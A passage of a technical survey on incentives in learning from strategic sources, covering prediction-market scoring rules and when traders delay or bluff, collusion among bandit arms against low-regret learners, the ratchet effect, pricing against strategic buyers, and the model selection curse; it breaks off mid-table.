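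The market maker, who runs the market and funds the payments, owes only the final score minus the initial one. According to *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010), its loss is at most c ln N in a market with N outcomes that starts with equal probabilities. For a yes-or-no event, this is about 0.69c. Without a subsidy, traders may withhold everything they know. Chen and colleagues cite "no trade" theorems, under which rational, risk-neutral traders with the same prior beliefs will not trade, because each takes an offer to trade as a sign that the other side knows something.

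The link to online learning is close. A market maker can run the logarithmic rule by selling contracts that each pay $1 if a particular outcome occurs. When it has sold qᵢ contracts on outcome i, the price of that outcome is

exp(qᵢ/c) / Σ exp(qⱼ/c).

Hedge uses the same formula for an expert's share, with experts in place of outcomes, total loss in place of −qᵢ and the learning rate η in place of 1/c. The market maker's maximum loss, c ln N, corresponds to (ln N)/η in Hedge's regret bound. A larger c means a larger subsidy and makes prices respond more slowly to trades, just as a lower η makes shares respond more slowly to losses.

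### The Alice–Bob–Alice game

The smallest game in which a trader can profit from delay has two traders and three moves. Alice moves first, then Bob, then Alice again. Suppose each privately holds a bit that is 1 with probability 0.4, independently of the other's. The event they are predicting happens if the two bits differ (the "exclusive-or" of the bits). Its probability is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the market starts there.

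If Alice's bit is 1, the event happens only if Bob's is 0, so her honest forecast is 0.6. If her bit is 0, her honest forecast is 0.4. Both are close to 0.48, so she earns only 0.019 on average by revealing her bit at once. Bob can then work out her bit from her forecast, so he knows whether the event will happen. He moves the forecast to 0 or 1 and earns 0.673 on average.

If Alice leaves the forecast at 0.48 instead, she and Bob swap expected payments. Bob has only one move, so he reveals his bit and earns 0.019. Alice then completes the forecast and earns 0.673, about 35 times what she would expect to earn by revealing her bit first.

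Now suppose both traders hold the same fair bit, and the event happens if the bit is 1. Whoever trades first moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0 or 1 and earns 0.693. The other earns nothing, so Alice should reveal her bit immediately.

Many cases lie between these two. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.5, and each trader has a signal that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Moving first is then better, but moving second still earns something:

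| What the traders know | Expected payment for revealing first | Expected payment for revealing second |
|---|---|---|
| The same fair bit | 0.693 | 0 |
| Two signals that are each 80% accurate | 0.193 | 0.126 |
| Two bits whose exclusive-or is the outcome | 0.019 | 0.673 |

In all three cases, the final forecast reflects both traders' information no matter who goes first or what Alice does at the start, so she and Bob divide a fixed sum. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (2018) uses this fact to show that Alice's best first move is the one that leaves Bob with the smallest expected payment.

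### Substitutes and complements

Chen and colleagues found two broad conditions that determine whether Alice should reveal her information immediately. Their paper combines results from two earlier conference papers, including one by Dimitrov and Sami (2008).

The first condition is that the traders' signals are independent given the outcome. For example, suppose customers bet on whether a product is made from good or poor materials, and each knows only whether their own unit broke in its first month. Each unit breaks independently, with a 1% chance if the materials are good and a 10% chance if they are poor. Under this condition, every trader is honest at the first opportunity in the only equilibrium. This holds for any finite number of traders and moves, provided that every signal changes its holder's belief and different signals lead to different beliefs.

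The proof shows that Bob's expected payment equals

(uncertainty about Bob's signal after Alice's move) − (uncertainty about Bob's signal given the outcome).

Uncertainty here means entropy, the standard measure in information theory. Alice cannot change the second term, so she wants her move to predict Bob's signal as well as possible, and an honest report does this best. With the 80% signals, Bob's payment is 0.627 − 0.500, or about 0.126, if Alice is honest, and 0.693 − 0.500 = 0.193 if she stays silent.

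The opposite condition is that the signals are independent before anyone knows the outcome, as with the bits in the exclusive-or game. Chen and colleagues give the example of an election in which each trader knows only their own vote, and the votes together decide the result. If each trader's signal also always affects the correct forecast, immediate honesty is not an equilibrium when anyone trades more than once. If the market has no fixed last move, no equilibrium reveals all the traders' information within a finite number of trades. If one did, the next-to-last trader to reveal information would do better to mislead the last one and then trade again.

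Gao, Zhang and Chen (2013) later showed that, with independent signals and a finite number of moves, traders delay for as long as they can. But many signals satisfy neither condition. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) gives a more general rule, based on whether signals are substitutes or complements. Two signals are substitutes if each adds less to the expected score when traders already know the other, and complements if each adds more. For a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and the look of the clouds are substitutes. Temperature and dew point are complements, because rain is likely when the two are close.

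Let V(X) be the expected score of a forecast based on information X. If Alice's first move reveals A′ and Bob's signal is B, Bob expects to earn

V(A′ and B) − V(A′).

With substitutes, this amount falls as Alice reveals more, so she should reveal everything. With complements it rises, so she should reveal nothing. Chen and Waggoner extend the argument to any finite number of traders and any order of trading:

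- If signals are strict, strong substitutes, everyone rushes to reveal their information in every equilibrium.
- If signals are strict, strong complements, everyone delays in every equilibrium in which traders also respond rationally to unexpected moves. Suppose three traders have their last opportunities on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. The Tuesday trader reveals nothing until the Monday trader has finished, and the Wednesday trader waits for the Tuesday trader.

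The converses of both results also hold. If signals are not strong substitutes, some order of trading has no equilibrium in which everyone rushes. Likewise, if signals are not strong complements, some order of trading has no equilibrium in which everyone delays.

"Strong" means that the condition must also hold for partial and noisy versions of a signal, because a trader may reveal only part of what it knows. The theorems also require that different sets of signals always lead to different forecasts, so that traders can infer one another's information from the price. The exclusive-or game violates this requirement, since the bits 0, 0 and 1, 1 lead to the same final forecast. The violation doesn't matter with only three moves, because Alice already knows her own bit and can use it to infer Bob's from the price.

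A trader can also hold both kinds of information at once. In an example adapted from Chen and Waggoner, a market forecasts two unrelated events. Alice and Bob both know the outcome of one event, and each holds one bit of an exclusive-or that decides the other. With the same probabilities as before, Alice's options are:

| Alice's first move | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal everything | 0.712 | 0.673 |
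| Reveal nothing | 0.673 | 0.712 |
| Reveal only the shared fact | 1.366 | 0.019 |

In 2018, Kong and Schoenebeck studied Alice's best strategy in the three-move game. *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (2020) treats her first move as a persuasion problem, in which she can disclose anything from nothing to everything she knows, and chooses how much knowing how Bob will respond.

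The same reasoning applies outside markets. Chen and Waggoner discuss a model of question-and-answer forums by Jain and colleagues, in which each participant posts one answer and chooses when to post it. The person asking draws a secret threshold at random, and the prize goes to the answer that raises the total value of the posted information above that threshold. If all the answers together are worth 10 points, an answer that adds 3 points to the earlier ones has a 30% chance of winning. Participants therefore post early if their knowledge overlaps and late if it builds on what others post. A machine-learning contest works similarly if entrants take turns improving a shared model and each earns a reward equal to the reduction they make in its test error.

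Whether signals are substitutes also depends on the scoring rule, but Chen and Waggoner show that a designer cannot always find a rule that makes every trader reveal information immediately. If the bits in the exclusive-or game are fair, for example, learning one bit alone does not change the odds of the outcome, so no scoring rule can reward a trader for revealing it first.

### Delay and bluffing

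Alice can keep Bob from profiting by delaying, which means leaving the forecast unchanged, or by bluffing, which means moving it against her own information and correcting it later. She loses nothing at the time by delaying, but a bluff brings an immediate expected loss that she has to recover from Bob's mistakes.

*Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* (2012) illustrates bluffing with a market on whether two privately held values, x and y, are equal. If the first trader signals the wrong value and the second trader believes it, the second trader moves the price to the opposite of the truth. The first trader can then profit by correcting the price. *The Structure of Signals* (2012) explains that complementary signals encourage bluffing because, if everyone is honest, the second trader can in effect combine both signals.

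A trader who understands the game will be more cautious. Chen and colleagues work out an equilibrium for a game in which Alice and Bob each see one of two coins and predict whether both landed heads. They allow Alice only two first moves, reporting honestly or reporting as if her coin had landed heads.

With fair coins, the market's forecast starts at 0.25. If Alice has heads, she moves the forecast to 0.5. If she has tails, she knows the event will not happen, but she pretends to have heads one time in three. When Bob has heads and sees a forecast of 0.5, he moves it only to 0.75, because Alice may be bluffing.

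Given Bob's response, a bluff breaks even on average. Alice loses ln 2 = 0.693 by moving the forecast to 0.5 instead of 0. Half the time Bob also has tails and moves the forecast to 0 himself, so she recovers nothing. The other half of the time he moves it to 0.75, and she earns ln 4 = 1.386 by correcting it to 0. She still does better overall than if she were always honest, because Bob's caution leaves her some profit when both coins are heads.

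But Alice would do better still if she were allowed to wait:

| Alice's first move | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 0.216 | 0.347 |
| Bluffs on a third of her tails | 0.288 | 0.275 |
| Leaves the forecast unchanged | 0.347 | 0.216 |

This follows from a theorem in the same paper. If signals are independent, the market starts at the correct prior probability, and Bob knows Alice's strategy, he earns less if she stays silent at first than if she makes any other first move. If the market starts elsewhere, she should first move it to the prior probability, which earns her a profit and reveals nothing about her signal.

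Bluffing therefore mainly threatens traders who believe what others report. If Bob always believed Alice's report of heads, he would move the forecast to 1 whenever he had heads too. If she had bluffed, she could then correct the forecast and make an unlimited profit under the logarithmic score. Against an opponent who knows her strategy, delaying is safer and more profitable than bluffing in these examples.

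### Does the information come out in the end?

Delay does not necessarily make the final forecast worse. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) cites a result by Ostrovsky (2012) that strategic traders always eventually combine their information if the market's contracts are "separable". Roughly, this means that prices cannot settle while traders all agree on the forecast but disagree about the state of the world.

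The exclusive-or of two fair bits fails this test. Alice's honest forecast is 0.5 whether her bit is 0 or 1, so Bob learns nothing from it and also forecasts 0.5. The market stays at 0.5 even though together they know the answer. Neither is being strategic, but their forecasts of the exclusive-or can't convey their bits. Adding a separate contract on each bit would solve the problem. If each bit is instead 1 with probability 0.4, the bits do move the price, so the information comes out, but late.

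The main drawback of delay is therefore that the information arrives late. A company that has to decide in March whether to postpone a launch gets little help from a forecast that becomes accurate just before the market closes in June. The theory also describes only what happens in equilibrium. *Designing Informative Securities* (2012) cautions that such equilibria can be hard to compute, and that it was an open question whether they always exist in prediction markets.

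### Discounting and other remedies

The most direct remedy is to pay less for later trades. In the discounted market scoring rule of Chen and colleagues, the market maker multiplies payments by a factor δ below 1 that compounds as trading continues. Traders whose signals are independent given the outcome remain honest, because they already wanted to trade early.

With complementary signals, the discount may have to be very large. In the exclusive-or game, the payment for the third move would have to fall by 97% before Alice preferred revealing her bit at once to waiting. In the coin game, a 38% cut would be enough. Even then, full honesty would not be an equilibrium in either game. If Bob trusted Alice completely, she could make an unlimited profit by bluffing, and discounting would not make that profit finite.

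Chen and colleagues therefore prove a weaker result for two traders with independent signals who take turns indefinitely. In every equilibrium, the forecast approaches the one that uses all the information, and the expected gap shrinks exponentially. The speed depends on the sum of what Alice and Bob could each expect to earn from moving first, divided by the total available. This ratio is 0.77 in the coin game and 0.056 in the exclusive-or game. If payments fall by 10% after every pair of trades, the theorem guarantees at best that the expected gap halves about every 12 trades in the coin game and every 1,400 trades in the exclusive-or game. The guarantee is weakest when the incentive to delay is strongest, though prices may converge faster in practice.

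Discounting also reduces the reward for new information. After 20 pairs of trades at this rate, a trader who learns something new earns only 12% of the original payment for it. Still, Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Axelrod and others in which a form of discounting led people to trade earlier in a different kind of betting market. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* compares three mechanisms that keep forward-looking forecasters honest and favours a discounted market scoring rule, which meets all the paper's requirements in almost all settings.

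A larger subsidy can keep traders honest without restrictions on what they know. Ghoneim and Williamson (2012), in *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, identify three conditions that are necessary and sufficient for honesty in ordinary scoring-rule markets, but consider them hard to satisfy in practice. They design markets that ensure honesty without these conditions, and show that the market maker's worst-case loss increases by the smallest amount that can achieve this.

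Traders who can move only once have no motive to bluff, but they may still have a motive to delay if they can choose when to move. Chen and colleagues analyse a game in which each trader moves once and one of them, Alice, decides who goes first. She chooses to go first if the traders' signals are independent given the outcome, and second if the signals are unconditionally independent.

The organiser can prevent both delay and bluffing by collecting one sealed report from everyone and paying each person by a proper score, much as in the expert-advice game. But then the traders can no longer combine their information themselves. In the exclusive-or game, if both bits are 1, Alice and Bob each honestly report 0.6. A learner that averages the reports also predicts 0.6, although the event cannot happen. To get the right answer, it would need information about how the two bits determine the outcome.

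## When does it pay to perform below one's ability?

A source gains by performing below its ability when the learner would respond to a good performance by demanding more. An accurate forecaster has no reason to hide its ability, because accuracy only brings it more influence. But a contractor who does a job cheaply, or a buyer who accepts a high price, reveals how much the other side could take next time. Hiding this usually means giving something up now, so whether it is worthwhile depends mainly on competition from other sources and on how long the source is willing to wait.

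### How agents can share a learner between them

In the hiring model of Braverman and colleagues, the learner chooses one agent (an "arm" in bandit research) each round, and that agent keeps whatever it does not pass on to the learner. The agents know the learner's algorithm, and each wants to keep as much as possible across all rounds.

Suppose a learner uses the bandit algorithm EXP3 to choose between two agents, each of which keeps whatever reward it doesn't pass on. One always produces 1 and the other always produces 0.8. If they compete, the first agent passes on slightly more than 0.8 and the learner soon hires it almost every time, so it keeps about 0.2 per round and its rival gets nothing. If both pass on nothing, the learner gets the same from each and hires each about half the time. The first agent then averages about 0.5 per round and the second about 0.4, so both earn more than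 they would by competing.

The agents need a way to stop each other from breaking this arrangement, and the methods available depend on what they can observe. In the explicit model, every agent sees whom the learner hired and how much that agent passed on, while in the tacit model, agents see only whom the learner hired.

Under explicit observation, two agents who both produce 1 can collude by each passing on nothing until the other passes something on, and everything from then on. If one deviates, its rival offers 1 in every later round. The deviator can then keep something only when the learner hires it despite its lower offer, and these amounts total at most the learner's regret. If the regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 200, an agent gains at most 201 by deviating, including 1 for the round in which it first deviates, whereas it earns about 5,000 by colluding. Low regret therefore helps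 the agents collude, because a low-regret learner quickly stops hiring anyone who offers less than a rival.

Tacit observation makes collusion harder, but Braverman and colleagues show that agents can still collude. The agents aim for equal shares of the work. Because they know the algorithm, they can calculate how likely the learner is to hire each of them next. An agent that has had less work than its rival and is less likely to get the next job offers a tiny amount θ; otherwise it offers nothing. These small payments steer the learner back towards equal shares. If an agent still falls far behind, it concludes that its rival has cheated and starts passing on everything.

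If the learner's regret over T rounds is at most R, two agents can set θ to √(R/T), which limits the learner's total revenue to about √(TR). For an algorithm with R = √(T ln T), the limit per round falls slowly toward zero as T grows, from about 0.06 over a million rounds to 0.02 over 100 million.

Sharing the work equally has to be worth at least as much to the best agent as competing. With ten agents, if the best produces 1 and the second-best 0.8, the best agent gets 0.1 per round from an equal share and 0.2 from competing. The proof for K agents therefore requires the best agent's lead over the second-best to be at most 1/K of its own value. Two agents can avoid this limit by sharing unequally. If they produce 1 and 0.3, the first can take 77% of the work, which is worth more to it than the 0.7 it would get by competing. Whether three or more agents can always find a suitable division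 is an open question.

*Strategic Arms with Side Communication Prevail Over Low-Regret MAB Algorithms* (Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2024) shows that agents can collude even if none sees the full record of who was hired. Each agent repeatedly averages its information with its neighbours' in a network and uses the result to estimate its chance of being hired. In a simulation with ten agents and 500,000 rounds, the learner earned 105,169, or 0.21 per round, although the best agent produced 0.9 on average. The simulation assigned the collusive strategy to the agents, so it doesn't show whether self-interested agents would discover it. The paper only sketches its proof that the agents would not lie to one another.

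These theorems all prove that a bad equilibrium exists, but they don't show that agents will reach it. Braverman and colleagues leave open whether the same algorithms also have equilibria in which the learner earns a good income. This kind of collusion is also difficult, because the agents have to know the learner's algorithm and the length of the game, and trust one another to do the same calculations.

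### Charging what the second-best agent could pay

Braverman and colleagues propose a different mechanism, based on the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. They assume that each agent's output varies around an average that only the agents know. The mechanism works as follows:

1. The learner hires each agent once and treats the amount w that it passes on as a statement of its average output.
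2. It tells the agent with the highest w what the second-highest amount was, and hires that agent for almost all the remaining rounds at this price. If the agent ever pays a different amount, the learner stops hiring it. If it always pays, it gets one free round, in which it may keep everything.
3. Every other agent also gets one free round.
4. Each agent then gets a further u + ln w free rounds on average, where u is a constant large enough to keep this number positive.

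The free rounds in step 4 serve as the reward in a proper scoring rule, which makes honesty worthwhile in step 1. Suppose an agent with average output μ raises its first payment from w by a small amount d. This costs it d and earns it about d/w extra free rounds, each worth μ. Raising w is therefore profitable only while w is below μ, so the best first payment is μ.

Winning the main contract does not change this. The winner pays a price set by another agent's statement, so it cannot lower the price by understating its own output. An agent who overstates its output to win may have to pay more than it produces. The agents also can no longer sustain the collusion described above, because honesty is each agent's best strategy whatever the others do.

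If three agents have average outputs of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 over 10,000 rounds, the first agent gives the learner 0.6 in about 9,986 of them and keeps about 0.3 per round. The learner's revenue is just under 6,000. In general, the learner's revenue per round approaches the second-highest average output as the number of rounds grows.

No truthful mechanism can guarantee more. To take more from a very productive agent, the learner must keep it from pretending to be less productive by giving less work to agents who appear less productive. Suppose the second-best agent produces 0.5 and the learner wants a fixed fraction α of the best agent's lead, whatever that lead is. The share of work the learner gives the best agent must then rise with each step in that agent's possible output. Braverman and colleagues show that after i steps the share must exceed α ln i. With α = 0.1, the share would have to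 exceed 100%, which is impossible, after about 22,000 steps.

The mechanism does all its learning at the start, so it fails if agents' abilities change later. To choose u, the learner must also know roughly how low an agent's average output could be. If the agents don't know their own averages, the learner must let them keep everything for about T^(2/3) rounds while they find out.

Braverman and colleagues also give a version for a mixture of strategic agents and agents who always pass on everything. It secures the greater of the second-highest average among the strategic agents and the highest average among the others. It evaluates agents by their averages over many rounds, with a tolerance of 8T^(−1/3) ln(KT). With three agents and 10,000 rounds, this tolerance is greater than 1, the largest possible output, and with a billion rounds it is still about 0.17. The guarantee is therefore mainly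 of theoretical interest.

### Limited budgets and honest mistakes

An agent whose output varies may produce less than the price it owes. *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2025) therefore assumes that an agent can never pass on more than it has just produced. For instance, an online shop can hide a sale from an advertising platform but cannot invent one. Under this restriction, the mechanism of Braverman and colleagues falls short of the second-highest average by an amount of order T^(2/3).

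Their own mechanism hires all the agents in turn and drops an agent once its payments are clearly below the leader's. The last one left must keep paying at least the second-highest average, and agents receive a cash bonus at the end. An agent who holds back gets less work: over 10,000 rounds, if the leader pays 0.9 on average, an agent able to pay 0.6 lasts for about 820 jobs if it does so, but only about 205 if it pays 0.3. Because holding back risks early elimination, the learner can offer a smaller bonus. Honesty is again each agent's best strategy, and the shortfall is at most of order √(KT log T).

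Esmaeili, Shin and Slivkins (2023), in *Robust Performance Incentivizing Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents*, study another mechanism, in online labour markets where workers want as many jobs as possible for as little effort as possible. A worker can do a job worse than usual to save effort, or better by working harder. The workers see only their own history, so they cannot collude in the ways described above.

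A worker may hold back even without collusion. If one worker can deliver quality 1 and the next-best can deliver only 0.7, the first can get nearly all the work by delivering slightly more than 0.7. Esmaeili and colleagues prove that no algorithm with vanishing regret can make top performance a worker's best strategy in every situation.

Competition between equally able workers solves this problem. If at least two workers share the highest ability and everyone knows what it is, standard algorithms have an equilibrium in which all the top workers do their best. One such algorithm is UCB, which chooses the option with the highest optimistic estimate. With enough top workers, no equilibrium has substantially lower revenue. If top quality is 0.9 and these workers produce 0.6 without extra effort, three are enough. For cases where nobody knows the highest ability, Esmaeili and colleagues add a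 bidding stage, which lets the platform secure the second-highest ability.

An algorithm should also cope with workers who do not play the equilibrium. UCB earns at least as much per round as the best honest worker produces on average, whatever the others do. A simple second-price mechanism lacks this guarantee because it permanently drops any worker who misses the target once. If ten equally able workers each miss the target on 1% of jobs, it will have dropped all of them after about 1,000 jobs, however long the contract was meant to last. If an algorithm tests everyone and then commits to one worker, that worker can stop trying as soon as the testing ends.

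### Agents who overstate what they can deliver

The incentive reverses when the learner chooses agents by what they promise. In *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2024), sellers on a platform describe how relevant their item is to each new user, and they want the platform to recommend their item as often as possible. The description does not change how much the user likes the item. If the platform believes the descriptions, every seller exaggerates, all the items look equally good, and the platform's regret grows in proportion to T.

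As a remedy, the platform compares the total reward that a seller's descriptions implied with the total that users actually produced. It permanently removes the seller if the first total exceeds the second by more than 2√(n log T), where n is the number of recommendations so far. With T = 10,000, this allows an average exaggeration of about 0.30 per recommendation after 400 recommendations and about 0.10 after 4,000.

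Honesty is then an approximate equilibrium, in that no seller can gain more than about √T recommendations by deviating. In every equilibrium, the platform's regret is also of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the number of sellers. Kleine Buening and colleagues obtain similar results when the platform does not know in advance how the features in a description relate to users' rewards. They suspect that exact honesty is incompatible with low regret when rewards are noisy.

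### The ratchet effect

Competition can't protect a learner that deals with only one source. Factory managers in planned economies were often such a source. A manager who exceeded this year's target received a higher one next year, so it was safer to produce less. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Martin Weitzman analysed it in 1980, and in 1985 Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole modelled a planner that cannot promise to ignore what it learns. Researchers have since tested for the effect in laboratory experiments.

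In a simple example, a buyer wants one item in each of two rounds and values both items at 1 or both at 0.4, but the seller does not know which. The seller asks a price p in the first round. If a purchase reveals the high value, the seller charges 1 in the second round, and if the buyer refuses, the seller charges 0.4. The buyer multiplies second-round gains by a discount factor δ, where δ = 1 means the buyer is perfectly patient.

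A high-value buyer who accepts gains 1 − p now and nothing later. If it refuses, it gains nothing now and 0.6 later, which is worth 0.6δ today. It therefore buys only if

1 − p ≥ 0.6δ.

The table gives the highest first-round price the buyer will accept. The last column gives the seller's average revenue over both rounds, assuming that half of all buyers have the high value, the seller does not discount second-round revenue, and indifferent buyers buy.

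| Buyer's discount factor δ | Highest acceptable price | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 1.05 |
| 2/3 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

With δ = 0.5, for example, half the buyers pay 0.7 in the first round and 1 in the second, and the other half pay only 0.4 in the second, for an average of 1.05 per buyer. With δ = 1, the high-value buyer refuses any first-round price above 0.4. The low-value buyer also accepts 0.4, so a purchase at that price doesn't reveal which type of buyer made it.

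A seller who could commit to charging 1 in both rounds, whatever the buyer did, would earn an average of 1.00. Adjusting the price to what the seller learns is therefore better for the seller only if δ is below 2/3. If the buyer is more patient than that, the seller would do better to commit to the fixed price.

### Learning prices from a buyer who can refuse

The same problem arises for algorithms that set prices over many rounds. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) is motivated by online exchanges for advertising space. Many auctions on these exchanges have only one bidder, so the seller's minimum price is in effect a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The same advertiser may receive thousands of such offers a day.

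A standard no-regret algorithm does not protect the seller. Suppose the advertiser values each advertising slot at 0.8 but refuses every price above 0.1. Higher prices earn nothing, so the algorithm settles at about 0.1. Its ordinary regret is low because no fixed price would have earned more given these refusals. Amin and colleagues therefore measure strategic regret, the difference between the seller's revenue and what the best fixed price would have earned from a buyer who accepts every price below its value. Here the strategic regret is about 0.7 per round.

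A fast search for the right price makes the problem worse. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2014) points out that if the seller starts at 0.5 and halves the range after each answer, a single false refusal can keep all later prices below half the buyer's value.

The first algorithm of Amin and colleagues, called Monotone, lowers its price slowly instead. It starts at 1, multiplies the price by a factor β after each refusal, and keeps the price for good once the buyer accepts. The recommended β is √T/(1 + √T), so over a million rounds each refusal lowers the price by about 0.1%. A buyer with value v who accepts price p gains v − p in this and every later round. By waiting one more round, it gains v − βp in every round from the next one on. It therefore accepts once

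p ≤ v(1 − δ)/(1 − δβ).

For a buyer with a value of 0.8 and a million rounds, the results are:

| Buyer's discount factor per round | Price it finally accepts | Seller's strategic regret, as a share of the buyer's total value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 1% |
| 0.99 | 0.73 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 0.40 | 50% |

Amin and colleagues measure the buyer's patience by its horizon, the sum of its discount factors over all rounds. The horizon is about 10 rounds for δ = 0.9 and 1,000 for δ = 0.999. They prove that Monotone's strategic regret is at most of the order of the horizon times √T.

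Lowering the price slowly also loses revenue when the buyer is honest. Mohri and Muñoz Medina prove that any algorithm that only lowers its price until the first acceptance has a regret of order √T or more for some buyers, even honest ones. Their alternative searches quickly, but whenever the buyer refuses a price, the seller repeats it for a fixed number of rounds before offering a lower one. If δ = 0.9 and the seller repeats each refused price for 50 rounds, the wait for a discount is long enough that a buyer who values the item at more than about 0.55 will accept a first price of 0.5. The regret of this algorithm is within a factor of log T of the lowest possible.

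Alexey Drutsa's *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions* (2017) improves on this for sellers who do not know how many rounds there will be. Many natural algorithms that raise the price only after acceptances and lower it only after refusals have regret proportional to T. Drutsa's solution never lowers its price, so the buyer can delay an increase by refusing but cannot obtain a reduction. Its regret is of order log log T, the best possible. This function grows very slowly, from about 2.6 for a million rounds to 3.0 for a billion.

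These results assume that the buyer's value never changes. For values that vary from round to round, Amin and colleagues have the seller alternate between testing a set of prices and using the one that earned most. The buyer has no reason to lie while the seller is using the best earner, because those answers don't affect later prices. Longer tests give more accurate estimates and also discourage lying, because a buyer who lies during a test misses purchases.

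### Why the seller must be more patient than the buyer

Amin and colleagues prove that for every pricing algorithm, there is a buyer against whom the strategic regret is at least one twelfth of the buyer's horizon. If the buyer does not discount, its horizon is T and the regret is at least T/12, so the seller never learns to charge the right price.

The proof reduces the repeated sale to a single sale. Once the seller has announced its algorithm, a buyer who plans ahead is in effect choosing from a menu, where each way of responding leads to a total number of purchases and a total price. The seller could have offered the same menu in a one-off sale, with no chance to learn. So the seller does no better against a perfectly patient buyer than if it had ignored the buyer's history.

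A buyer can refuse to buy now in order to get lower prices later, and a seller can give up revenue now to test prices and set better ones later. If the buyer is impatient and cares much less than the seller about later rounds, the seller needs only a short period of losses to find out the buyer's value.

Amin and colleagues argue that advertisers are impatient in this way, since an advertisement for a film is almost worthless long after the release. But the theorems depend on patience per round, and rounds on an advertising exchange are very short. An advertiser that discounts by 10% a day and takes part in 10,000 auctions a day has a horizon of about 95,000 rounds. Against Monotone with the settings above, it would refuse to buy until the price fell below 0.01, which would take about 4,800 refusals, or half a day. This advertiser is not impatient in the sense that the theorems require, although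 the seller can use a more suitable algorithm if it knows how patient the buyer is.

Other limits on manipulation can take the place of impatience. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) studies a leader who sets incentives using an estimate of a follower's private characteristics. The follower can act against its immediate interest to mislead the leader, but the total squared size of its deviations is capped. If the cap stays constant as the length of the game, T, increases, the leader's regret grows only with log T. If the cap grows in proportion to T, so does the regret. This happens because a leader who can tell similar followers apart gives each of them a reason to imitate another, much as in Braverman and colleagues' model.

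Güçlü and colleagues also find that a little manipulation can help the leader. In their example, the leader's estimates have a systematic error, and the follower's attempts to shift them happen to correct part of it. With a larger budget, the follower pushes the estimates too far and the leader is worse off.

### When the bidder's algorithm gives its value away

Many advertisers now leave bidding to a learning algorithm, which may reveal information that a careful human buyer would hide. Okumura (2026), in *Robust Learning with Private Information*, considers a buyer who knows how much it values the item but must learn which bids are profitable, and a seller who can adapt its prices to what the algorithm does.

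In the ratchet example, the buyer's value is either 1 or 0.4. If the buyer uses EXP3, the seller can learn which value it is by charging 0.7 for a while and watching how often the algorithm buys. At this price, a purchase gains 0.3 for a high-value buyer and loses 0.3 for a low-value one, so the algorithm soon buys often if the value is 1 and rarely if it is 0.4. The seller then charges just under that value for the rest of the game, and the algorithm keeps buying because each purchase still brings a small gain.

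Okumura proves that a seller can do this to any buyer who uses a no-regret algorithm, with any finite set of possible values. The buyer's share of the gains from trade falls to zero in the long run. A strategic buyer would refuse the price of 0.7 to keep later prices low, but a no-regret algorithm evaluates its choices using the prices that occurred, without accounting for how different choices would have changed those prices.

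Other standard algorithms fail too. UCB reveals the buyer's value through the number of times it tries each option. An algorithm that tests all its options and then commits to one is even more vulnerable, because the seller can offer good terms during the tests and then charge the highest price the rules allow, even if this is more than the item is worth to the buyer.

The solution is to test the options in a way that doesn't depend on the buyer's value. Okumura's algorithm first tries every option on a fixed schedule and records the average terms of each. It then searches for the best option while checking that the terms stay close to those it recorded. If they change too much, it permanently stops buying. The seller must therefore choose its terms before it learns anything about the buyer, and it loses future sales if it later changes them too much.

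This protects what the buyer would have kept in a one-off sale. If 30% of buyers have the high value, a seller who makes a single offer earns 0.4 by charging 0.4 and 0.3 by charging 1, so it charges 0.4. High-value buyers then keep 0.6, as they do in the long run under the new algorithm. Against EXP3, the seller would raise its average revenue from 0.40 to 0.58 and leave every buyer with almost nothing. If half the buyers had the high value, the best single offer would be 1, and buyers would keep nothing even in a one-off sale. Okumura proves that no algorithm that learns successfully against fixed terms can improve these guarantees for one kind of buyer without worsening them in some other case.

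The guarantee applies only in the limit of a very long game. Over a million rounds, with values and prices of up to 1, the fastest-learning version first tries each option 1,000 times, and its check would allow the average price to eventually rise by about 0.34. A slower version first tries each option about 24,000 times and would allow a rise of about 0.08.

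## When do people withhold or alter the data a model is fitted to?

People gain by withholding or altering data when the fitted model would then treat them better. Data providers usually want something from the model itself, such as a loan, the right dose of a medicine or a prediction close to their own opinion, whereas the forecasters and contractors in earlier sections wanted influence, prizes or work. Providers may control the features the model uses to make a prediction about them, or the examples it learns from. All the incentives below can arise when a model is fitted only once, although refitting it can strengthen or weaken them.

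### The model selection curse

A person can benefit from lying about themselves to a statistician even if both want the same result. In *The Model Selection Curse*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2018) consider a person who reports one yes-or-no characteristic to a statistician, who then chooses an action on the person's behalf. Both want to minimise the squared distance between this action and the person's ideal one. The statistician estimates the ideal from data on other people, but ignores the characteristic if it seems to make too little difference. Many statistical methods select variables in this way to avoid fitting noise.

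Suppose the action is a dose of medicine and the characteristic is smoking. The ideal dose is 10 mg for non-smokers and 11 mg for smokers, but the statistician has only one noisy observation from each group. Each observation is 1 mg too low with probability ¾ and 3 mg too high with probability ¼, so the errors average zero. If the observations differ by at least 4 mg, the statistician keeps smoking as a variable and gives each patient the dose observed for the group they report. Otherwise everyone gets the average of the two observations. A regression with a fixed penalty of 8 for including the variable follows this rule, because including it reduces the squared error by half the square of the difference, which is 8 when the difference is 4 mg.

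The possible doses for a smoker are:

| Observation, non-smokers | Observation, smokers | Probability | Dose if the smoker is honest | Dose if the smoker lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 56.25% | 9.5 | 9.5 |
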